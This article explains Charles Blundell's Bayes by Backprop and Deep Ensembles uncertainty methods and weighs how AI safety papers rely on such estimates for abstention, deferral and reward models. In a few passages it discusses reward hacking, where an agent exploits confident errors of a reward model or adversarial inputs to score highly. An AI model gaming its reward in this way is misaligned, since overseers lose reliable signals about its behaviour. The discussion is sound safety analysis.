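# Charles Blundell's Uncertainty Methods and Their Place in AI Safety Arguments

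## How Bayes by Backprop and Deep Ensembles measure uncertainty

Charles Blundell is a research director at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and co-developed Bayes by Backprop (2015) and Deep Ensembles (2016) there. Both are widely used methods for measuring how uncertain a neural network's output is. Blundell did a PhD in the group of the statistician Yee Whye Teh, according to the group's page at the University of Oxford.

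Blundell and Cornebise introduced Bayes by Backprop with Daan Wierstra and Koray Kavukcuoglu in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced Deep Ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The first author, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is another former student of Teh's.

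A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer on many examples and adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes those directions. A network that sorts inputs into classes outputs one probability per class, and these sum to one. The largest probability is often an unreliable measure of how far to trust the answer.

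### A cat on the dog website

*The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of a thesis on uncertainty in deep learning, gives the example of a website that names the breed of dog in a photo. If a user uploads a picture of a cat, the model will still name a dog breed, because every label is a breed and the probabilities have to sum to one. It might output "husky, 97%", but that figure only compares huskies with other breeds. Ordinary training does not force it down when the photo shows no dog.

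The cat is an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike those in the training data. If the inputs in general start to differ from the training data, for example because the site becomes popular among people with bad phone cameras, the term is distributional shift. The website lacks a good estimate of its predictive uncertainty, which is how unsure the model is about its output for a given input, expressed as a probability distribution.

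That uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A blurred photo may fit two breeds equally well, for example, and more photos of the same kind would not settle which one it shows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could remove it. The cat is an example, because the training data included no cats.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are right. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A website that names the right breed 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. Good calibration matters most for abstention, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a human when confidence is too low.

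The usual arithmetic for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty needs several plausible models instead of one. It uses entropy, written $H$, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$\text{epistemic} = H[\text{average prediction}] - \text{average of } H[\text{each prediction}]$$

If two networks classify the same photo and each returns 50% husky and 50% malamute, the average is also 50–50 and has an entropy of one bit. Each separate prediction also has an entropy of one bit, so the epistemic part is zero and the photo is ambiguous. If one network instead returns 100% husky and the other 100% malamute, the average is still 50–50, but neither prediction has any entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. A user who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart.

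The definitions are looser than they seem here. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, points out that measuring additional features of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of the usual data removes the epistemic part, but a single observation obtained in a different way removes all of it. The website has a similar problem, since a million more dog photos would give it no information about cats.

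Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, sets out rival definitions. One is based on how much models disagree, another on how many models could still explain the data, and a third on how well the training data support the prediction. If the data have ruled out all but two models, and those two flatly contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is very high under the first definition and very low under the second.

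Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, with finite data, the entropy formula only estimates the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, though people often read its result as that uncertainty itself. The estimate is sometimes very bad, because the average entropy of the current models need not match the entropy that would remain with unlimited data. It is safest to read the formula as a measure of how much the current models disagree. That disagreement depends heavily on how the models are produced, which differs between Blundell's two methods.

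### Bayes by Backprop

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight. Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the dog photos about as well, and some of them would give a different answer on the cat. Bayesian statistics keeps them all in play. It starts from a prior $P(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights before any data come in, and moves to the posterior, the distribution over the weights that takes the training data $D$ into account:

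$$P(w|D) = \frac{P(D|w)\,P(w)}{\int P(D|w')\,P(w')\,dw'}$$

To make a prediction, one would run every possible network on the input and average the outputs, weighting each by its posterior probability.

Nobody can do this for a network of useful size. The denominator is an integral over all the weights at once, and the network's layered non-linear functions leave no exact way to solve it. Trying every combination of weights is also infeasible. The largest network in the 2015 paper has 2.4 million weights, and even if each could take only two values, the number of combinations would have more than 700,000 digits.

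Blundell and colleagues therefore look for a simpler distribution $q(w|\theta)$ that comes as close to the posterior as possible. In their main version each weight gets its own bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of every other weight. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they part. Minimising the divergence from a posterior that nobody can compute sounds circular, but it expands into

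$$\text{KL}[q(w|\theta)\,||\,P(w|D)] = \text{KL}[q(w|\theta)\,||\,P(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D|w)] + \log P(D)$$

and the intractable integral sits entirely in $\log P(D)$, which does not depend on $\theta$. Drop it, and what remains is the cost that the algorithm minimises:

$$\mathcal{F}(D,\theta) = \text{KL}[q(w|\theta)\,||\,P(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D|w)]$$

The KL term, or complexity cost, rises as the learned distribution moves away from the prior. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up paper, explains that with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, this cost acts on the means like weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. It also keeps the bell curves from collapsing, because the divergence grows without limit as a standard deviation shrinks to zero. The other term, the likelihood cost, falls when networks drawn from $q$ give high probability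 to the correct training answers. It narrows a weight's curve when the data constrain that weight closely. Otherwise, the complexity cost keeps the curve wide, and this width represents the uncertainty that the data have not resolved.

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had proposed this kind of approximation in 1993, and Alex Graves had taken it up in 2011. The 2015 paper added an unbiased way to compute the gradients, and one that works with priors other than Gaussians. A single training step goes like this:

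1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ for every weight from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
2. Set $w = \mu + \log(1+\exp(\rho))\cdot\varepsilon$. The method stores $\rho$ instead of $\sigma$, because $\sigma = \log(1+\exp(\rho))$ is positive whatever value $\rho$ takes.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute $f = \log q(w|\theta) - \log P(w) - \log P(D|w)$, a one-sample estimate of the cost.
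4. Compute the gradient for the mean, $\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}$, and for the spread, $\Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\exp(-\rho)} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$.
5. Move both a small step downhill: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\Delta_\mu$ and $\rho \leftarrow \rho - \alpha\Delta_\rho$.

Step 2 confines all the randomness to $\varepsilon$, which has no adjustable parameters, so ordinary calculus gives the gradients with respect to $\mu$ and $\rho$. Both updates reuse $\partial f/\partial w$, which backpropagation computes anyway.

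A weight with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$ has $\sigma \approx 0.69$. If the draw is $\varepsilon = -1$, the network runs with $w \approx -0.19$. If $\partial f/\partial w$ is then 0.4, a lower weight would reduce the loss. If we ignore the direct terms $\partial f/\partial\mu$ and $\partial f/\partial\rho$, gradient descent lowers $\mu$. The gradient for $\rho$ is $0.4 \times (-1) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.2$, so $\rho$ increases and the weight's distribution widens, because the noise in this draw moved the weight in a direction that reduces the loss. When a weight needs a precise value, noise in either direction raises the loss, so the distribution narrows over many steps.

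After training, the method draws several sets of weights, runs the network on the input with each set, and averages the results. It doubles the number of trained parameters, and each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Blundell and colleagues first tested Bayes by Backprop on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 held out for testing. They trained networks of three sizes, each with two hidden layers. They tried both a plain Gaussian prior and a "scale mixture" prior, which blends a wide bell curve with a very narrow one so that most weights start close to zero while a few can grow large.

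| Test error on MNIST | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, scale-mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

At 1,200 units, the method had a test error of 1.32%, against 1.36% for dropout, a difference of four images in ten thousand. Blundell and his coauthors call the performance comparable, which is fair. With a Gaussian prior, the method did worse than plain training at both larger network sizes, so the benefit depended on a good choice of prior and did not come from being Bayesian as such. Test error also measures only accuracy, so a network could score 1.32% even if its standard deviations were meaningless.

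A pruning experiment gives some evidence that they do mean something. The authors ranked the weights of a trained network by $|\mu|/\sigma$, the size of the mean relative to the spread, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. Removing 75% of the weights left the error at 1.24%. With 95% gone it was 1.29%, and with 98% gone, 1.39%. So the ratio does pick out weights the network can do without, although this still says little about whether the spread of its *predictions* is right. (The paper also fits a curve with gaps in the data, where the uncertainty widens as one would hope.)

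In the mushroom task, an agent uses the uncertainty to decide whether to eat a mushroom, given a description of it. The task is a contextual bandit, a simple trial-and-error learning problem in which an agent gets a description of a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, but never finds out what reward the other actions would have brought. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 half the time and 5 the other half, so −15 on average. Leaving the mushroom alone gives 0. Eating therefore has a higher average reward than leaving it alone when the chance that the mushroom is edible exceeds 75%.

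An agent that always takes the action with the best predicted reward can get stuck on a worse action. If its early estimates favour not eating, it doesn't eat, and so gets no data that could correct the estimates. The Bayes by Backprop agent uses Thompson sampling. At each step it draws a set of weights from $q$, takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights, observes the reward and updates $q$. In the experiment, the agent averaged two draws. While the curves are wide, different draws favour different actions, so the agent tries both. As it collects data, the curves narrow and its choices become more consistent.

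Blundell and colleagues scored the agents by cumulative regret, the total difference between an agent's reward and that of an oracle that always knows which mushrooms are safe. The purely greedy agent ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. An agent that acted at random 5% of the time kept exploring for too long. The Bayes by Backprop agent ate some mushrooms and left others from the start, and soon made almost no mistakes. These results are averages over five runs on one small dataset, and the other agents acted at random at fixed rates, so the results show little more than that the sampled weights carry useful information. In this task, uncertainty about a mushroom is a reason to try it.

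"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" acknowledges that variational methods, including Bayes by Backprop, are known to underestimate uncertainty, though this caused no trouble in its experiments. They tend to do so because the KL divergence heavily penalises $q$ for assigning probability to weights that the posterior rules out, but hardly penalises it for missing weights that the posterior allows. If several quite different settings of the weights fit the data, the bell curves will tend to gather around one of them.

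### Deep Ensembles

A cruder way to get several different settings of the weights is to train the network several times. Deep Ensembles does this, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present it as a recipe with three parts.

The first is to train with a proper scoring rule, a way of grading probabilistic predictions in which the best expected score goes to the true probabilities and to nothing else. Suppose that 70% of photos of a certain kind show huskies. Under the logarithmic score, the log of the probability given to the correct answer, a prediction of 70% earns −0.61 on average and a prediction of 99% earns −1.39. Overconfidence costs points. Grade by the raw probability instead of its logarithm, and the best policy would be to predict 100% every time. Most classifiers already train on the logarithmic score, under the name of cross-entropy loss, so for them nothing changes. For regression,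 where the target is a number, the network has to output a variance alongside its usual prediction and train on

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

A large predicted variance reduces the penalty for missing the target $y$ but increases the logarithmic term, so the network lowers its loss by predicting a large variance only where its errors are large.

The optional part is adversarial training. For each training example, the algorithm makes a copy, shifted by up to 1% of the input range in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains on that too. This is meant to make predictions change smoothly around the training points. It helped on MNIST, but on SVHN, a set of digit photographs, it helped a single network slightly and the effect faded as the ensemble grew. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Simple and Scalable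 Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), one referee called adversarial training the weakest part of the work and found the link between smoothness and calibration vague, and the results support this criticism.

The last part is the ensemble, which averages the predicted distributions of $M$ networks, five by default. Each network trains separately on the full training set, with its own random starting weights and data order. The older practice of giving each network a random resample of that set hurt performance, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

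Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call deep ensembles non-Bayesian, since the method has no prior over the weights and does not try to compute a posterior. They also distinguish its purpose from that of Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the candidate models is true and spreads weight across them only until the data show which one. An ensemble always weights its networks equally, which can work better when none of the candidates is true. Another NeurIPS referee considered the lack of a mathematical framework or guarantees a drawback. The method does lack them, but the Bayesian theory describes the exact posterior, which Bayes by Backprop does not compute either.

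For regression, the ensemble's overall variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the predicted means. Say five networks predict means of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The average mean is 3. The squared means are 4, 4, 9, 16 and 16, which average 9.8; add the variance of 1 to get 10.8, subtract $3^2 = 9$, and the total is 1.8. Of that, 1.0 is the noise that each network predicts by itself, the aleatoric part. The other 0.8 comes from the scatter of the five means around 3. This is the disagreement, the difference between the members' predictions on one input, and it serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. A common shortcut at the time was to train networks that output only a mean and to use their scatter as the whole uncertainty. Here that would report 0.8 and miss more than half.

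For classifiers, the paper defines disagreement as $\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m\,||\,p_E)$, the summed divergence of each member's prediction $p_m$ from the ensemble average $p_E$. This is $M$ times the epistemic term in the entropy formula for the husky and the malamute. Both quantities miss errors that all the networks share, so if five networks all return "husky, 97%" for the cat, their disagreement is zero.

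The largest test used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The share of test images whose top-ranked label was wrong fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The negative log-likelihood, which also penalizes misplaced confidence, fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789. On both measures, five networks achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that ten did. Adding the second network cut the error by 1.7 percentage points, while adding the tenth cut it by about 0.05.

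This is what one would expect from averaging, which cancels the part of each network's error that comes from its random start but not the errors that all the networks share. A curve of 18.3 + 3.9/$M$ passes within a quarter of a percentage point of all ten error rates in the paper, which suggests that an ensemble, however large, would still misclassify around 18% of the images. Training and memory keep growing in proportion to the number of networks, so ten networks need ten times as much of both as one. A third NeurIPS referee complained that the paper never discussed running time. Using five networks is practical for small image classifiers but demanding for very large models.

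## What AI safety papers ask of uncertainty estimates

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which came out about six months before Deep Ensembles, describes five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. One of the problems is distributional shift. For example, a robot that learned its job on factory floors might use the same harsh cleaning materials in an office, or might try to wash a pet with soap if it has never come across one.

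According to AI safety papers, a model given new data should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing poorly so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. Detecting poor performance is sometimes easier than performing well. For example, a website that classifies dogs has no label for a cat, but it could still report that its answer is probably wrong.

An older way to handle shift is to reweight the training data. This assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Each training example counts in proportion to $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, which is how common such inputs are in use divided by how common they were in training. Suppose blurred photos make up 1% of the dog website's 10,000 training photos but half of what users upload. Each blurred photo then counts 50 times and each sharp one about half a time, so the 100 blurred photos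 carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the result is about as reliable as one from 400 photos. Reweighting can't help with cats, because the training data has no cat photos to reweight. Amodei and colleagues also point out that nobody can test the assumption that the right answers stay the same, because it concerns answers that nobody has labelled, so a system that relies on it could fail silently.

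### Blundell's work in the 2016 paper

*Concrete Problems* cites two papers that Blundell co-wrote. It cites Bayes by Backprop in its discussion of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. If the score comes from a neural network, the agent may find adversarial examples, inputs that fool the network into scoring them highly. Amodei and colleagues suggest training the network on such examples and add, without explaining how, that weight uncertainty "may also help". Presumably an input that fools one setting of the weights will not always fool another drawn from the same distribution, but the 2015 experiments on digits and mushrooms did not test this.

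The other paper, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell, Alexander Pritzel and Benjamin Van Roy, 2016), changes how DQN explores. DQN is a network that takes a game screen as input and estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Agents of this kind usually explore by taking a random action now and then. The paper instead gives the network ten output branches, or heads, each with its own estimates. At the start of each game, the agent picks one head at random and acts on its estimates until the game ends. If that head overrates an untried path, the agent follows that path to its end.

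They tested this on a chain of $N$ positions with the best reward at the far end, where the agent has to keep moving right to find it. Any method that explores one step at a time needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ games on average to learn the best policy, which is 611 games for a chain of 20 and more than half a million for a chain of 30. Bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew far more slowly. On 49 Atari games it ended up about as good as ordinary DQN, but it reached human performance 30% faster on average. "Bootstrapped" refers to training each head on its own random sample of the data, but the Atari agents did about equally well without the sampling, so the final version trained every head on all the data. The heads then differed because of their random starting weights and separate learning targets. Deep Ensembles later relied on random starting weights too.

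Amodei and colleagues cite this work three times. They first mention it as a possible danger, since "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions". A cleaning robot that commits to a mistaken idea for a whole episode might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, which a robot acting at random is unlikely to do. They then cite the work as a source of uncertainty estimates for risk-sensitive algorithms, which try to make very bad results rare. Finally, in discussing distributional shift, they leave open whether the method can estimate how well a model will do on new data.

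An uncertainty estimate can be both a danger and a tool because agents can use it in different ways. Suppose action A has an estimated reward of 5 with a spread of 1, and action B has 4 with a spread of 3. A common rule for exploration adds the spread to the estimate, which gives 6 for A and 7 for B, so the agent tries B. A cautious rule subtracts the spread from the same estimates, which gives 4 and 1, so the agent chooses A. Blundell's mushroom and Atari agents used uncertainty as a reason to try things, while the aim in safety papers is mostly for agents to hold back when they are uncertain.

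### The argument in five premises

The published version of Deep Ensembles links uncertainty estimates to safety in its first paragraph. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, including Blundell, cite *Concrete Problems* for the point that overconfident errors "can be harmful or offensive", and conclude that practical applications need good uncertainty estimates, which is a fairly modest claim. Later in the paper, they suggest trusting the model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise turning to a human or a simpler model.

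For this to make a system safer, several things have to be true:

1. Confidence is calibrated on familiar inputs.
2. Uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, such as the cat.
3. When uncertainty is high, the system has something safe to do.
4. The signal survives optimisation against it. An agent in search of high scores may find inputs that the scoring model gets wrong with complete confidence.
5. All this works for the largest models at a cost that developers will pay.

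Not every use needs all five premises. A machine that reads postcodes doesn't need the one about optimisation if nobody is trying to fool it. An AI agent that acts on its own in new situations probably needs all five. Better estimates could help with four of the premises, but they cannot create a safe option where none exists.

### Whether there is a safe response

In the mushroom task, an agent can safely score 0 by leaving a mushroom alone. Suppose it could also give up one point to have an expert identify the mushroom. If $p$ is the chance that the mushroom is edible, eating it scores $20p - 15$ on average and asking scores $5p - 1$, so asking is the best choice when $p$ is between 20% and 93%. For mushrooms that are edible 75% of the time, an agent that asks averages 2.75 points, while an overconfident agent that puts the chance at 97% eats them all and averages zero. Good uncertainty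 estimates are therefore worth a lot when asking an expert takes few points and there is no hurry.

Many tasks have neither a safe default action nor a workable way to ask a human for help. Doing nothing can be dangerous, and Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. They also note that there may be no time to ask a human, or that it may be unclear what to ask. If a system transcribes an hour of speech and reports 70% confidence in the whole transcript, its user still doesn't know which words to check. Amodei and colleagues cite early work on finding the uncertain parts of an output.

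*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) includes among its examples of helpful outputs an alarm that sounds when the car cannot determine what to do and the passenger has to take over. The paper gives the range of a car's laser sensor as about 100 metres, which the car covers in 3.3 seconds at 30 metres per second. At that speed, the passenger would have about three seconds to look up, understand the problem and steer.

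The paper's main proposal, which does not depend on a handover, is that each component of the car's software should pass its uncertainty on to the next. Suppose an oncoming vehicle is about to turn across the car's path, but the vision component has missed its indicator. If that component passes on only its best guess, "going straight", the planner has no reason to slow down. If it passes on an 80% chance of going straight and a 20% chance of turning, the planner can weigh the disadvantages of braking against the harm of a crash. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as braking, the car should brake whenever braking would remove more than a 0.1% chance of a crash. This is a good solution to the lack of time, but it requires better estimates, which must be accurate even for chances of one in a thousand. A model can look well calibrated overall and still be far off at that level.

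*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* cites the 2016 safety paper but none of Blundell's three papers. It favours Bayesian neural networks and suggests leaving dropout on during prediction as a practical method. It warns that approximate methods can underestimate uncertainty when they assume too much independence, which would apply to Bayes by Backprop. It also questions whether ensemble uncertainties can be combined meaningfully across components. That objection seems weak, at least for Deep Ensembles, whose averaged output is a probability distribution that a planner could use much as it would use dropout's.

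Even when there is time to ask, the human may not know the answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists kinds of work that people struggle to evaluate, including machine code, large corporate networks and folded proteins. The paper proposes that AI assistants help, but the assistants can also make mistakes, and it leaves open whether those mistakes would accumulate.

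The number of questions matters too, because a learning agent may take too many actions, or act too fast, for anyone to check. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warn of alarm fatigue, in which operators stop paying attention because so many alerts are false. Even a good detector can cause this when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs, about 50 of every 51 alerts are false.

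Some responses to uncertainty have to be prepared in advance. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, which works as long as they can list everything that might go wrong. A more general approach is to allow only actions from which a trusted policy could still recover. For example, the helicopter may dive if the trusted policy could pull out in time. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined this approach with the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The combination seems necessary because the prediction that the helicopter can pull out may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

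A system can also reduce its uncertainty before it acts. It can move closer to a speaker it can't hear, or try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. This is exploration with a limit on the possible damage. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares buying a tiger to learn about tigers with buying a book about them.

So the premise holds for tasks where a default action sacrifices little or a competent human has time to answer. For other tasks, it depends on engineered safeguards that an uncertainty estimate can trigger but not replace.

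### Reward models and human monitors

The 2018 paper applies uncertainty estimates to reward models, which learn from human feedback to score another model's outputs. Those scores then train the other model. Leike and colleagues want reward models to provide uncertainty estimates for two reasons. During training, the estimates can help identify which outcomes a human should rate next. An agent can also defer to a human, or choose a low-risk action, when the reward model's uncertainty is high.

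The paper cites Blundell's Bayes by Backprop as one of five examples of Bayesian methods that scale to neural networks, and his Deep Ensembles for the remark that ensembles are "a very strong baseline". It then says that handling unfamiliar states reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide in 2018.

They also match each approach to the challenges it might address. For uncertainty estimates, they list the amount of feedback, distributional shift, and the gap between the reward model and the behaviour the agent learns. They leave out reward hacking, the problem under which the 2016 paper had placed Bayes by Backprop. The omission is reasonable because an agent that trains against a reward model is in effect searching for the model's mistakes, and uncertainty estimates don't flag mistakes the model makes with confidence.

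Hendrycks and colleagues, including John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, are more concerned with the people who supervise a model. People who cannot tell when to override it may defer to it too often and give up too much control. In the reward-model proposal, by contrast, the machine is supposed to defer to the human. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Deep Ensembles as one of eight papers on calibration for typical data, and call calibration on data unlike the training set "the greater challenge".

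The 2016, 2018 and 2021 papers are all research agendas, and none tests Blundell's methods. They cite the methods as examples of available techniques, and their arguments depend little on who invented those techniques.

### Doubt about human values

The argument has another problem when a model has to judge what people value. Suppose people rate medical advice and prefer reassuring answers to accurate ones, and five reward models learn from many of these ratings. The raters agree, so there is little noise and aleatoric uncertainty is low. The five models also agree, so epistemic uncertainty, as an ensemble measures it, is low too. Yet all five give high scores to false reassurance, and more ratings of the same kind would only make them more confident.

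Unlike the label on a photo of a dog, which records the dog's true breed, a rating of a piece of advice records only what a rater preferred at the time. That preference is indirect evidence of what people value. The important uncertainty here is whether collecting such ratings and training on them was a good way to learn what people value. Disagreement among ensemble members that differ only in their random initialization cannot measure this uncertainty, because they all share the same ratings and training procedure.

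One reply is to vary the things in doubt. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several different stand-ins for the same goal. A model that learned from ratings given a year later, when patients knew how things had turned out, would probably disagree with the first five about false reassurance, which would be a useful warning. But someone has to think of collecting those later ratings, and Amodei and colleagues concede that some bad behaviour might score well on all the stand-ins at once.

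Another option is to give the agent a probability distribution over what its user might want. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does this in a formal model where the user knows the goal and the agent must infer it. Leike and colleagues point out that the result depends on the quality of the agent's starting distribution. By Bayes' rule, if that distribution gives zero probability to what the user wants, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

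## Whether the estimates hold on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

### Calibration on familiar inputs

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_s - \text{confidence}_s\right|$$

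Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and zero, and each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.10. The formula ignores the direction of a gap, so answers that were right 90% of the time at 70% confidence would also have a gap of 0.20, though overconfidence is usually more dangerous than underconfidence.

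Low calibration error does not guarantee useful confidence estimates. A model that gives 80% confidence on every answer and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence cannot be used to identify the wrong answers. Any threshold for abstaining would either keep every answer or reject them all. A second model is also right 80% of the time, but it gives 100% confidence on half its answers, all of them right, and 60% on the rest, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is also zero, but abstaining on the less confident half removes every mistake.

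The Brier score does distinguish these models. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the first model scores 0.16 while the second scores 0.12. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures for this reason.

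The estimates mostly hold on familiar images. Ovadia and colleagues found similarly low calibration errors for most methods when the test images were like the training images. One of those methods, temperature scaling, divides a trained network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This takes almost no extra computation, so calibration on familiar inputs is little reason to train five networks instead of one.

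Ensembles help more with regression. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared them on ten datasets with MC-dropout, which leaves dropout on during prediction and averages several runs. On the Energy dataset, the ensemble's typical error was larger, at 2.09 against 1.66, but its negative log-likelihood was much better, at 1.38 against 1.99, because it better estimated how far off its predictions might be.

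### Letters, objects and dogs

The original evidence about unfamiliar inputs starts with a curve. Blundell and colleagues trained networks on noisy points from

$$y = x + 0.3\sin(2\pi(x+\varepsilon)) + 0.3\sin(4\pi(x+\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon$$

and looked at the predictions where there were no points. An ordinary network settled on one continuation of the curve and reduced its variance to zero. With Bayes by Backprop, the band containing the middle half of the predictions widened, as it should when many continuations fit the data. This was a single curve with a one-dimensional input, so it shows only that the method can behave this way.

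In a harder test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST digits and tested them on images of letters in the same format. No digit is the right label for a letter, so the best response is to spread the probability evenly. They measured this spread with the entropy of the averaged prediction. On letters, entropy rose much faster with the number of networks in an ensemble than with the number of runs in MC-dropout. MC-dropout stayed almost certain about some of the letters.

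Averaging helps because the networks often make different mistakes. If five networks each put 90% on a different digit, the average puts only about 19% on each of those digits. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the networks share, and they agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

The results were similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. In a third test, which closely resembles the dog website example, networks trained on the dog photos in ImageNet were tested on its other photos. Uncertainty about the non-dogs rose with the size of the ensemble. Histograms show this increase, but there is no figure for how many non-dogs would pass a given threshold.

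"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" includes a test that resembles abstention. It mixes images of digits and letters, discards every answer below a confidence threshold, and measures accuracy on the rest. Any answer to a letter counts as wrong, so with 1,000 digits and 1,000 letters, accuracy cannot exceed 50% without a threshold. If a threshold of 90% keeps 900 digits, all correctly labelled, and 100 letters, accuracy is 90%. If it keeps 600 letters instead, accuracy falls to 60%, even though the model does equally well on digits. In the experiment, MC-dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, while the ensembles did much better. This is good evidence for ensembles over MC-dropout, but letters are an easy case because most look little like digits.

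### What happens as images get worse

Ovadia and colleagues, including Lakshminarayanan, ran a much larger comparison. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities to two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. This produced 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The correct labels stayed the same, so a good model's confidence would fall at the same rate as its accuracy.

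Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruption increased. The table gives the calibration error across all the corrupted versions. The upper quartile is the error that the worst quarter of those versions reached or exceeded.

| Calibration error | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
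| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC-dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling fixes calibration in a typical case but helps much less in the bad ones, because its temperature is chosen on clean images. Ensembles have the lowest upper-quartile calibration error on both datasets. For safety, the upper quartile matters more than the median. The ensembles' advantage does not come simply from having more weights, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. The first five networks in an ensemble provided most of the gain.

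Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles did best on most of their measures, but not all. One of their tests used 37 million records of online adverts, where the task is to predict clicks, and they simulated change by replacing some of the categories with random ones. The ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, against 0.097 for a single network and 0.085 for MC-dropout. The ensemble was still better at ranking adverts by their chance of a click at most levels of change.

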